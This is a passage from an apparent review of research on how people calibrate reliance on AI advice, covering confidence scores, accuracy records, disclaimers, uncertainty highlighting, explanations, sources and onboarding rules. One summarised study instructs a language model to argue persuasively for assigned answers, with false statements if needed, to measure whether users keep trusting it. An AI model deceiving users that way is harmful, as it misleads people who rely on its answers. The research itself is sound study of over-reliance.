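In the income experiment, people who saw the AI's confidence scores had about twice the odds of following right advice as people who saw no score. They had lower odds of following wrong advice when its score was low, but 2.8 times the odds when its score was high. Over all eight wrong predictions, these last two effects roughly cancelled. That balance depends on the researchers' choice to give half of the wrong predictions high scores. The scores would have helped people more if most wrong predictions had low scores, and could have done harm if most had high ones.

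The confidence group scored 82.5%, above both the AI's 80% and the 78% scored by people without AI. Simply following the AI more or less often can't produce such a score, so people must have become better at choosing when to follow it. The group's 3.5-point advantage over people who saw only the prediction was borderline statistically significant. On questionnaires, the groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the AI or how well they thought it knew its limitations, so the researchers would have missed the effect if they had asked only for opinions.

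Some people find confidence scores hard to use. In the animal task, the AI gave some wrong answers with very low and almost equal probabilities for both animals. Among participants with stronger mathematics, those who watched a video explaining these numbers rejected more of those answers than those who had not watched it. Among participants with weaker mathematics, the viewers rejected fewer. Most of these differences were not significant, and some viewers had chosen to watch, but Suresh and colleagues found this pattern in all five ability groups, two with weak mathematics and three with strong.

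Modern AI systems, including language models, tend to be overconfident. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked whether people can learn to correct for this. They showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. Each colour had the same number of dots, so only the confidence score could help them. The AI was right half the time. Its scores were reasonable in one group, too high in another and too low in a third. In the fourth they were reversed, so low confidence meant the AI was probably right.

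| Confidence scores | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

After 50 trials, people coped with scores that were too high or too low as well as they did with reasonable ones. Li and Steyvers describe this learning with an equation. Let c be the confidence the AI reports and v the person's belief that it is right:

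log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's baseline trust and w is how strongly they respond to the score. Someone who takes every score at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. After each trial the person adjusts both numbers in proportion to how surprised they were. The model matched participants' judgments on 75% of trials.

At the start, b was about 0.6, so people treated an AI that reported 50% confidence as about 65% likely to be right. By the end, b had fallen to −1.9 in the overconfident group, so people in that group treated the same report as about 13% likely to be right. This was much closer to the AI's actual accuracy, since it was almost always wrong when it reported 50%.

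Participants found reversed scores much harder to use. By the later trials, 44% of that group were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. The w of these struggling participants had dropped to about zero, so they had learned to ignore the scores but not to read them backwards. The participants who did learn to reverse the scores had adjusted w about 30 times faster after the AI's mistakes.

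These were easy conditions for learning. The AI's scores for right and wrong answers differed so much that a perfect observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly, and feedback was immediate. People also had no opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's. The income experiment also gave feedback on every decision, but confident mistakes still misled people. The two results are compatible because practice can teach people to discount an AI's scores when they are all too high, but an occasional confident mistake looks just like the many confident answers that were right.

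### A record of recent performance

A record of the AI's recent accuracy can show that a published figure no longer holds, and people who see the outcomes can keep one themselves. Ventura and colleagues cite controlled studies in which the accuracy people observed influenced them more than stated accuracy or confidence did. Kokje and colleagues describe an experiment by Carragher and Hancock in which people relied more on the better of two face-matching systems even though nobody had told them how accurate either was.

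Seeing an AI perform well can lead people to rely on it too much. Kokje and colleagues also describe a study by Fysh and Bindemann in which people first completed a round with feedback where all of the AI's predictions were right. They then followed the AI more and made more errors when it was wrong.

Much less is known about chatbots, which argue for their answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 difficult two-choice questions alone, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, a language model that OpenAI has since retired. The researchers instructed the model to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, with false statements if necessary. In the first four discussions, it argued for the right answer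 every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always contradicted the student.

In some versions but not others, students saw the correct answer after every round, so they could tell the model had been wrong four times running. The fifth question was either one they had been very unsure about or one they had answered correctly with about 95% confidence. The table shows how many adopted the model's answer in the fifth round.

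| Fifth question | Correct answers shown? | Model right in rounds 1–4 | Model wrong in rounds 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

When students weren't shown the correct answers, those who were unsure were not significantly more likely to follow a model that had been right four times than one that had misled them four times. Students later rated the model that was always wrong as less accurate than the one that was always right, so they had some sense that something was amiss, but it did not change what they did.

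When shown the correct answers, 61% of unsure students still followed the model that had been wrong every time. If someone initially regards every level of accuracy as equally likely, then after an adviser gives four wrong answers out of four, the probability that its next answer is right is (0 + 1) / (4 + 2), or about 17%. The students had been right on about half of these questions, so they should have kept their own answers.

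The 61% overstates the model's influence, because Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of such unsure students would have switched by chance. Not every switch was a mistake, since the model was right for about half the students in that round. Across the whole experiment, accuracy on the fifth question fell from 51% before the conversation to 47% after it.

Reliance fell most when students saw the correct answer after each round and had a firm opinion of their own. Under these conditions, 21% gave up a right answer for a false one from a model that had been wrong four times, which was no longer clearly above the 3% expected to switch by chance. When the model gave only a one-line hint and no arguments, 6% switched. A new argument may distract people from a model's bad record, although the effect of the record did not differ significantly between conversations and hints.

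Feedback also made confident students more likely to abandon a correct answer when the model had a good record. When they knew that the model had been right four times, 67% did so, compared with 38% when they had not seen the answers. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and that people lose it more than they gain it, but this comparison suggests that confirmed successes can still increase it considerably. Four right answers are decent evidence that the model is generally accurate, but weak evidence that it is right on a question where the person is almost certain of a different answer.

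A final experiment tested members of the public with a newer model, GPT-5. 90% switched to the model's answer after it had been right in all four rounds, compared with 55% after it had been right in only two. When the adviser was another participant, the figures were 51% and 45%. A poor record therefore reduced reliance on the AI more than reliance on a person, perhaps because people expect software to behave consistently.

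Most chatbots don't have instructions to deceive, so these are worst-case figures. Ordinary users may still be more like the students in the rows without correct answers, since people usually ask about things they don't know and may find out much later, or never, whether the advice was good. None of the experiments showed students a tally, such as "wrong in the last four rounds", so they had to notice the pattern themselves. A visible count might have had more influence. The researchers did warn everyone that the adviser might not always be correct, but this general disclaimer evidently did little.

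### Comparison with explanations

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) is an influential early comparison of confidence scores and explanations, using a task where people and the AI were about equally good. Confidence scores helped people match their trust to the AI's reliability, but did not make their decisions more accurate. The researchers suggested that people also need knowledge the AI lacks. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of little use to someone who doesn't have a better one. The researchers were sceptical about explanations of single predictions.

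Behzad and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Ahn and colleagues that compared telling people how accurate an AI is with giving them a more interpretable model. Both had modest effects on how well people did, but only the accuracy information clearly raised trust. That increase is a benefit only if people trusted the AI too little to begin with.

Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, compared explanations with facts about the situation, not about the AI's reliability. They call these facts "contextual information", but "task context" is clearer. In their experiment, 180 people played a spacecraft commander deciding whether a probe should land on Mars. Each participant studied six charts of the planned descent, made a decision, saw the AI's verdict and decided again. The AI was right 60% of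 the time and failed in particular weather conditions.

Some participants first saw the task context, which was the probe's position, the weather and the angle of entry. Others got a one-sentence explanation with the AI's verdict, and the remaining groups got both or neither. About 70% of final decisions were correct in the group that got neither, compared with about 80% in each of the other groups. Explanations and task context therefore helped about equally, and giving both helped no more than giving one.

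The explanation and the task context seem to have worked differently, though. People who got only an explanation changed their decisions to match the AI's somewhat more often. People who saw the task context over-relied less and were better at identifying the conditions in which the AI failed. Nobody had told them that the AI was weak in bad weather, but they could see the weather and notice when the AI's verdicts stopped making sense. Showing users task context may help them find weaknesses that the developers have not documented.

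The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers took the data for the groups with neither aid and with task context alone from earlier experiments, so they had not randomly assigned people across all four groups. People who saw the task context also learned the AI's assessment of whether conditions were safe, which was always correct. They may have become better at judging landings, which would raise Ph, their chance of being right themselves, without improving their estimate of the AI. Nobody saw an accuracy figure or a confidence score, so the experiment can't show whether an explanation would help people who already have either of these.

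## Disclaimers, hints and explanations in chatbot answers

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers, and they write just as fluently when they are wrong. Most also carry a notice that they can make mistakes, which is a very vague form of context information. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested whether adding a warning to each answer, or changing the answer's text, would help people judge the answer better.

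### Four versions of the same advice

The researchers gave 400 people two reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of items in two photographed jars. The law questions had five options each and required no legal knowledge. One jar held 403 chickpeas and the other 856 jellybeans, with many hidden from view in both. Participants answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, and answered again. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice on a law question was right or wrong, and whether the estimate for a jar was about right, too low or too high.

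Each person saw one version of the advice throughout:

- Plain: GPT-4o recommended an answer and explained it.
- Disclaimer: the same text ended with a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to one's own problem, since the model might not know the full context.
- Highlighting: a red background marked words to which the model had given a probability below about 37% as it wrote them, and a pink one marked those below about 61%.
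- No stated answer: the text argued for one of the options without naming it. For the jars, it gave the steps of the calculation and left out the last one.

### Less reliance on wrong advice, and on right advice

Bo and colleagues used the two reliance ratios but extended relative self-reliance to cases where the person and the AI gave different wrong answers, so switching from one wrong answer to another counts as over-reliance.

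For the jars, advice counted as right if following it would have improved the person's first estimate. People can also follow an estimate partway, which the researchers measured like this:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A person who ignores the advice scores 0 and one who adopts it fully scores 1. The table uses three cut-offs for what counts as relying on the AI. Each cell gives relative AI reliance, then relative self-reliance.

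| | Plain | Disclaimer | Highlighting | No stated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law questions | 0.66 / 0.44 | 0.71 / 0.56 | 0.52 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.63 |
| Jars: moved at all towards the advice | 0.91 / 0.15 | 0.91 / 0.22 | 0.93 / 0.23 | 0.67 / 0.43 |
| Jars: moved more than halfway | 0.80 / 0.39 | 0.74 / 0.47 | 0.80 / 0.42 | 0.45 / 0.55 |
| Jars: moved all or nearly all the way | 0.47 / 0.68 | 0.39 / 0.79 | 0.30 / 0.77 | 0.34 / 0.67 |

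With plain advice on the law questions, people followed 66% of the right advice and 56% of the wrong advice, so they could barely tell the two apart. Highlighting reduced the share of wrong advice they followed to 38%, but it also reduced the share of right advice they followed to 52%. Leaving out the answer had a similar effect. In both groups, the fall in over-reliance was statistically significant. The fall in useful reliance was not, though it was too large to dismiss.

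The jars show the cost more clearly. When people had to finish the calculation themselves, they moved more than halfway towards 45% of the good estimates and 45% of the bad ones. They were using the advice less, and no more selectively than if they had tossed a coin. (The paper reports the fall from 0.80 to 0.45 as non-significant but the smaller fall from 0.91 to 0.67 as highly significant, so the first of these is probably a misprint.)

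Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the law questions, where people who saw it followed 71% of the right advice and 44% of the wrong. Bo and colleagues measure this by dividing the first rate by the second, which gives 1.62, compared with 1.17 for plain advice. This ratio favors caution, because someone who followed only 10% of the right advice and 5% of the wrong would score 2. Subtracting the second rate from the first is safer, and the disclaimer still does best, with a gap of 27 percentage points, compared with 21 for no stated answer, 14 for highlighting and 10 for plain advice.

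There is modest evidence that the disclaimer worked better than plain advice, but hardly any that it worked better than the other two methods. Its ratio was the only one of twelve to differ significantly from plain advice, and it rests on two questions. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in 25. The version without a stated answer came fairly close on the same questions, with a ratio of 1.54.

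None of the versions significantly changed how many questions people got right. Across all groups, accuracy on the law questions rose from 36% before the advice to 46% after it. It would have reached 62% if people had always known whether to follow the advice or their own answer. The broad definition of over-reliance may partly explain why accuracy did not change significantly between versions. Nearly two thirds of first answers were wrong, so much of the wrong advice went to people who were already wrong. Rejecting it improved their relative self-reliance but did not make their answers correct.

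The payment scheme may have added some noise. People could earn a bonus for a right answer both before and after the advice, so an unsure person had a reason to give two different answers. In every group, this hedging would look like reliance on the AI.

### Confidence and time

People also rated their confidence before and after reading the advice, and a gain in confidence generally did not indicate that they had used the advice well. On the law questions, confidence rose more when people made the wrong choice about whom to follow than when they made the right one. When the versions were analyzed separately, this difference was significant only for highlighting. With the disclaimer, people who adopted the AI's answer gained less confidence when it was wrong than when it was right. For the jars, only the version without a stated answer produced larger gains after right choices than after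 wrong ones.

The researchers measured effort by dividing the time people spent on the advice by the time they had spent on their first answer. Leaving out the final number nearly doubled this ratio for the jars compared with plain advice. Highlighting slowed people down on both tasks, and the disclaimer made little difference. People rated all three altered versions as less helpful than plain advice, and highlighting also made the advice seem less accurate.

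### Why the simplest method did best

Bo and colleagues attribute the result to effort. A disclaimer leaves the recommendation easy to read and gently prompts people to reconsider it. The other versions make the advice itself harder to use, and some people ignore it when working it out seems to take more effort than it is worth. This fits the jar task well, where leaving out the sum discouraged people from using both good and bad estimates.

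The difference between the tasks also makes sense, because someone who takes the reminder seriously can reread five options and test the argument against them, but can't count beans that are out of sight. The timing data don't quite support this explanation, though, since people who went back to check should have taken longer, and the disclaimer group hardly did. Perhaps the reminder only made them quicker to reject an argument that already looked weak to them, or the effect was partly luck.

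A more basic problem with highlighting is that the colours showed the probability the language model had assigned to each word it chose, which is different from the probability that a statement is true. A word in a true statement can have a low probability because a synonym would also fit, while a false number can have a high one. Participants learned that the colours meant uncertainty but not how the researchers had calculated it. According to Bo and colleagues, earlier research on AI-written code found it more useful to mark the parts that a programmer was likely to edit.

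A later experiment found that highlighting uncertain words can increase reliance. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. People who saw the uncertain words in red agreed with the model 73% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw plain text. The increase was about the same for right and wrong answers, and accuracy stayed at about 65%.

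The two results are less contradictory than they look. Bo's participants had already committed to an answer, so seeing words in red gave them a reason to keep it. Those answering the medical questions saw the model's text from the start, and if only a few words were red, they may have assumed the rest was reliable. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest a similar explanation when they describe the marks as local reassurance. Another of their displays split the answer into reasoning steps and showed the uncertainty of each. It did not raise agreement, but people opened fewer links and ran fewer web searches, apparently because they treated the display itself as a check.

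### Will people keep noticing a disclaimer?

Participants in Bo's experiment saw the disclaimer four times in about ten minutes, but a regular chatbot user could see it thousands of times. The researchers warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that usually prove unfounded.

Evidence from computer security suggests that people could come to ignore disclaimers they see repeatedly. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed users for three weeks and found that they heeded standard warnings much less as time went on. When the warnings kept changing in appearance, the share that users heeded fell more slowly and was still high at the end. Users could start ignoring a chatbot's disclaimers sooner, since they can usually carry on without responding to them.

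Most people also already know that AI can be wrong. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 American adults, in which 70% thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. When respondents marked up sample notices, they disliked statements that AI can be wrong and preferred reminders to check the results. Some wanted to know how to check, or how often the AI fails. Google employees ran the survey with the Ad Council, a non-profit that runs public-service campaigns. The survey measured what people liked, which may not be what changes their behaviour. Still, the disclaimer in Bo's experiment was mainly an instruction to verify, so its success may not extend to a bare "AI can make mistakes".

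In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (2026), Nagashima, Hladký and Rief found that students in classrooms asked for more help in a maths program after learning that its AI agent might make mistakes. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (2024), Bo, Kumar and colleagues report that students in a classroom study said they would like information about how well the system performs.

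Bo and colleagues suggest keeping a disclaimer effective over time by including it in the conversation in varying words, or by showing it only where errors are especially common. The second idea seems better, because users can then see which answers are more likely to be wrong.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

All four versions in Bo's experiment contained reasons, so it could not isolate their effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) varied whether answers gave reasons. They asked 308 people eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictitious AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The answers included a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

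The researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why a given answer was correct, so it wrote competent arguments for wrong answers too. The explanations were arguments that an answer was true, and may not reflect how a model arrived at it. The links came from the AI search engine Perplexity and led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
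|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. They also made people more confident in both cases, and less curious. When Theta gave a wrong answer and nothing else, 65% wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% when it added an explanation.

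Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. People followed Theta more often when it was right than when it was wrong only if its answers included sources. The first row looks backwards because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so the false answer often seemed more plausible.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. Participants chose whether to open links, so some of this difference may be because more careful people opened them.

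Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of their protection against wrong answers. On these figures, the explanation raises people's scores by about 6.5 points when the AI is right and lowers them by 8.7 when it is wrong, so it raises the overall score once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. Current chatbots easily exceed that on ordinary factual questions, though the explanation would still make people worse at catching the remaining errors. The calculation assumes that people would treat a more accurate AI as they treated Theta.

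Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so the three questions may also have differed from the others in other ways. None of the right answers contained a contradiction. Kim and colleagues propose software that finds contradictions and points them out. Nobody has tested whether this would also make people reject right answers that contain a slip in the reasoning.

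Asking the chatbot to justify its answers may be a poor substitute. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried again with suggested prompts, such as requests for sources or for reasons the answer might be wrong. They changed their final answer in only three of 47 attempts, but became more confident in 19 and less confident in eight.

### Comparing the experiments

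The experiments don't allow a ranking of these methods, such as one with sources and disclaimers at the top and explanations at the bottom. Kim's participants never answered alone, so their agreement with wrong answers includes their own mistakes. There were probably many of these, since fewer than half of the people in a pilot study knew the answer to any of the questions. Bo's participants answered first, and the disclaimer might help people less if they haven't.

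The experiments also started from different baselines. Bo and colleagues added a disclaimer to advice that already contained an explanation, while Kim and colleagues added explanations and sources to a bare answer with no disclaimer. Unlike ordinary users, participants in both experiments could not freely consult the web or question the chatbot while deciding.

Across these results, people judged advice better when they had something to check it against. A good source can contradict the answer above it, and two population figures can contradict the claim they are meant to support. An explanation written to defend whatever answer the AI has given doesn't help people check that answer unless it contains a mistake. The disclaimer contains no evidence about any particular answer, and it helped only on the law questions, where people could find the evidence by rereading the question.

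## Teaching users when to rely on a particular AI

A disclaimer or an accuracy figure leaves users to work out which answers to doubt. Onboarding can teach them rules, such as "rely on the AI for photographs of empty roads at night". Developers have to find out where the AI does better or worse than its users before they can write such rules. Users then have to remember the rules and recognise when they apply, which has proved at least as hard.

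### Leaving people to work out the rules

An early attempt let people infer rules for when to rely on an AI from examples. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) had crowd workers answer questions about Wikipedia passages. For each question, workers could answer themselves or press a button to let a simulated AI answer. The AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. The 50 people in the training group did not see the AI's answer before choosing, so they had to go by what they had learned about it.

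They had learned it from nine practice questions. After each one they saw the right answer, the AI's answer, two contrasting examples and a list of words typical of that kind of question. Then they wrote down a rule in their own words and could consult it later.

Only 25 of the 50 wrote accurate rules, even though the AI's strengths and weaknesses were more clear-cut than any real AI's. Fourteen wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, such as "AI is good at people" when it was good at questions about musicians. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. Only 14 of a second group of 50 worked out the rules after training with explanations, which highlighted words that had influenced the AI.

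The trained group scored 58 out of 100 on the test questions, no better than an untrained group that could see the AI's answers. Those who had written accurate rules scored 63 and the rest 54, but careful readers may be better at both writing rules and answering questions. Even the people with accurate rules often ignored them. The AI scored 53 on average on the questions they handed to it, compared with 47 across all the questions, so their choices were little better than random. They did much better on the questions they kept, scoring 74 compared with 58 in the untrained group.

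### How IntegrAI finds and words the rules

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, gave the job of finding the rules to software. Their method, IntegrAI, has five steps:

1. Collect answers from people working alone, and from people working with the AI but without training. The second set records their present habits, meaning when they rely on the AI.
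2. For each example, compare the person's loss with the AI's. In the simplest case the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a right answer. Mark the example "rely" if the AI's loss is lower and "ignore" otherwise.
3. Search for groups of similar examples in which people's present habits cost them most.
4. Have a language model describe each group in words.
5. Teach people the descriptions, each with its rule.

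The third step needs a measure of what a rule is worth:

Gain = sum over the group of (loss with present habits − loss when following the rule)

The benefit of teaching people when to rely on an AI depends on how much they already rely on it. Suppose that on a group of 50 images, people alone make 20 errors and the AI makes 5. If people rely on the AI for a random half of the images, they make 10 + 2.5 = 12.5 errors on average. The rule "rely here" would cut this to 5, preventing 7.5 errors. If they already relied on the AI for a random nine in ten images, they would make 6.5 errors on average, and the same rule would prevent only 1.5. A list of the AI's strong and weak areas would not show this difference, because the AI is equally good in both cases.

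The software turns each image or text into a list of numbers so that examples with similar content lie close together. It then looks for groups of nearby examples with a high gain. A group must be neither tiny nor very large, and the designer can require that most of its examples carry the same mark, so that one rule suits nearly all of them.

To write the description, the language model receives 15 examples from inside the group and five from outside. The software then searches for two counterexamples, the outside example that best fits the description and the inside example that fits it worst. It adds both to the lists, and the model writes a new description. In one illustration, the group consisted of photographs of empty highways at night. The first description mentioned the darkness and the weather but not the absence of cars. After the software found counterexamples, including a crowded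 city street at night, the model specified that the highway was uncongested.

In each lesson, the user answers one example from a group and learns whether they and the AI were right. They then read the rule and the description, see how accurate people and the AI are on that group, and can browse more examples. At the end they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

### What the lessons achieved

Mozannar and colleagues tested IntegrAI on two tasks. In the first, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars, with an AI that gave a verdict, a confidence score and a box around any light it found. In the second, people answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of language models that covers school and university subjects. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, gave them an answer and a one-sentence explanation. Each group had about 50 people, and each person judged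 20 images or answered 15 questions.

Some groups of participants saw recommendations, either alongside lessons or instead of them. When a case belonged to one of IntegrAI's groups, the rule and description appeared next to the AI's answer. In the traffic-light task, one group of participants practised with feedback but received no rules.

| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
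| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With practice and feedback only | 80.4% | – |
| With lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

In the traffic-light task, lessons raised people's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points (5.2% in the paper's introduction), a significant gain that made them more accurate than the AI. They also decided faster, taking 5.9 seconds per image instead of 7.8.

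Everyone who worked with the AI, with or without lessons, had first read a card about its accuracy, so the gain from the lessons is in addition to any from ordinary disclosure. The card was not much use, though. It reported, for instance, that the AI was right on 86% of images without traffic lights and 62% of those with one to four. Users could apply these figures only if they already knew whether the image contained traffic lights, which is what they needed the AI to help them decide.

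The experiment does not show that IntegrAI's lessons work better than plain practice. People who only practised with feedback improved by 3.2 points. Because this gain was not significant, the researchers conclude that familiarity with the task can't explain their result. But the lessons' 2.2-point advantage over practice could easily be chance. A simulation also suggests that the search for groups adds only a little. Someone who followed ten IntegrAI rules exactly would have been right on about 82% of the images, compared with 81% for rules from older methods.

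Adding recommendations did not help people who had already taken the lessons. Their accuracy was 79.9%, close to the AI's own, compared with 82.6% after lessons alone, though this drop could be chance. They pressed the button to adopt the AI's answer on 67% of images, compared with 26% after lessons alone. They may have stopped applying the rules carefully once they could follow the recommendations instead.

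On the exam questions, lessons made no difference. Recommendations alone lowered accuracy by about five points and added six seconds per question. The drop in accuracy would be statistically significant in a single test, but not after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

### Why the exam questions were different

Mozannar and colleagues point first to the 20-point gap between people and the AI. A rule to ignore the AI prevents errors only where people do better by themselves, and a gap that wide leaves few such areas. This could also explain why recommendations did harm. Someone who follows a mistaken "ignore" on a question they can't answer replaces a decent source with a guess. The extra six seconds are consistent with this, since people would have needed them to attempt the questions themselves.

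The AI's explanations may also have made the lessons redundant. GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote that the options did not contain a clear answer, or that the question lacked needed information. People could use these remarks to identify particular answers to doubt, which is more specific than anything they could learn from a lesson about which subjects to be careful with.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for other causes. They first checked whether GPT-3.5's mistakes followed teachable patterns, and found that they did. They called a subject error-prone if the model got at least a third of its questions wrong. Every mathematics subject met this threshold, as did two health subjects, which contained 37% of the health errors.

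IntegrAI was not good at describing the subjects where the AI was known to be error-prone. Another language model rated how well its descriptions matched those subjects on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means that a description leaves out important details. The descriptions scored between 2.4 and 3.1 on the exam questions. A simpler method, showing GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common, scored as high as 4.5 in mathematics and 3.5 in health. The comparison is a little unfair because IntegrAI was built to find places where people's habits go wrong, and the researchers had it search only for the AI's errors.

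Third, Stringham and colleagues suspected a problem with how the original study had measured success. People who learn that the AI is weak in a subject may still get the answer wrong because they don't know the subject either. So the researchers asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students and their friends, only whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions. After teaching them IntegrAI's descriptions, the researchers asked about the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 people became better at anticipating the AI's failures, and the average improvement was large.

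There was no untaught group, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the questions twice. The lessons also backfired in places:

| Subject | Correctly anticipated before lessons | After lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Where people got worse, they had apparently applied descriptions to questions the descriptions did not fit. The 2021 crowd workers who wrote that the AI was "good at people" had made a similar mistake, but they wrote their own rules, while here the rules were supplied. Giving people written rules is only a partial solution if they still have to decide which cases each rule covers.

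The new measure also leaves out Ph, the person's own chance of being right. An AI that gets 40% of the questions in a subject wrong meets the threshold for "error-prone". But people working alone in the original study got only 53% of the questions right, so someone at that level should follow an AI that gets 60% right. Stringham and colleagues describe guidelines of the form "do not use the AI for this subject", which would make that person's answers worse. IntegrAI's gain formula avoids this mistake because it counts people's errors as well as the AI's. Stringham and colleagues don't say what to tell users who can't do the task themselves and know that the AI is unreliable.

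### Warnings attached to the weak cases

If people struggle to match cases to rules, the software can do it for them. IntegrAI did this by recommending what people should do. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, 2023) instead showed users how the AI performed on the type of case they were facing and let them decide. This is context more than training, although users also learned from it as they went.

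In one study, 225 people each did one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images or identifying birds. A third of them worked alone, a third saw a simulated AI's answers, and the rest saw both the answers and descriptions of the AI's behaviour. Everyone who saw the AI's answers was told it was 90% accurate. It was right on 95% of the 20 ordinary cases, but on only 40% and 20% of two weak groups of five cases each. The descriptions appeared with each case from a weak group, for example that the model was 20% accurate for this type of review.

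People who saw the AI's answers and the notices did about 14 points better on the reviews and eight points better on the birds than people working alone. They did no better on the satellite images, but people working alone scored about 90% on those. None of the overall gains over people who saw the AI's answers without notices was significant, but the study had about 25 people per group and could detect only large effects.

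In the review task, the improvement came from the 20 ordinary cases. People sensibly trusted the AI more when there was no notice, since the lack of a warning meant it was probably right. They did not improve significantly on the ten reviews with notices. This is odd, because a review is either genuine or fake, and if an AI is right 20% of the time on a two-way choice, answering the opposite is right 80% of the time. Hardly anyone seems to have done this, much like the people in Li and Steyvers' experiment who never learned to read reversed confidence scores. An instruction to choose the other answer might have worked better than the accuracy figure.

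The bird task shows that a warning can help when people are able to act on it. The AI often confused two kinds of woodpecker that people working alone could tell apart. People who saw the AI's answers without notices did significantly worse than those working alone. With the notices, they looked for themselves and did about as well as people without AI. People again gave the AI similar ratings for trust and helpfulness with and without the notices, even though their performance changed.

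### Explanations as teaching material

Explanations usually come with each answer, when people have little time to study them. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) moved them into a tutorial. The task was again to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was a simple statistical model that weighs individual words, and it was right 86% of the time. It had learned patterns that few people would guess, such as that reviewers who invent a stay tend to write "Chicago" where real guests mention particular places.

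In the first experiment, 480 people each judged 20 reviews without the AI's help. Most had first taken one of five tutorials. One gave written guidelines, for example that genuine reviews say more about the room and its location. Three others each used ten example reviews, which people judged before seeing the right answer and the AI's verdict, with suspicious words in red and reassuring ones in green. The researchers picked the examples differently for each of these three. The fifth tutorial combined guidelines and examples.

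People were right about 60% of the time after any of the tutorials. This was better than without training, but the improvement was statistically significant only for the guidelines and the randomly chosen examples. Carefully chosen examples worked no better than random ones. Whether and how people were trained explained about 3% of the differences between them.

Interviews with 16 engineering students suggest why the benefit was small. All 12 who had studied examples were puzzled about why certain words counted as deceptive. Several memorised the words, and one recited that "husband", "I" and "Chicago" were deceptive. The highlights showed which words had influenced the AI, but not why those words would be a sign of lying. The written guidelines came closer to explaining this, and most people in the large experiment who had read them found their tutorial useful.

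In the second experiment, another 480 people took the combined tutorial, and most then received help with each review. Coloured highlights raised their accuracy from about 60% to about 70%, and also showing the AI's verdict or its accuracy did not improve this significantly. Lai and colleagues take this as a sign that trained people can do well while making more of the decision themselves. But someone who sees seven red words and three green ones can easily guess the AI's verdict, so the highlights may have worked partly as advice. Because everyone took the tutorial, the experiment can't show whether it was needed. In an earlier study by Lai and Tan, people reached similar accuracy with hardly any training.

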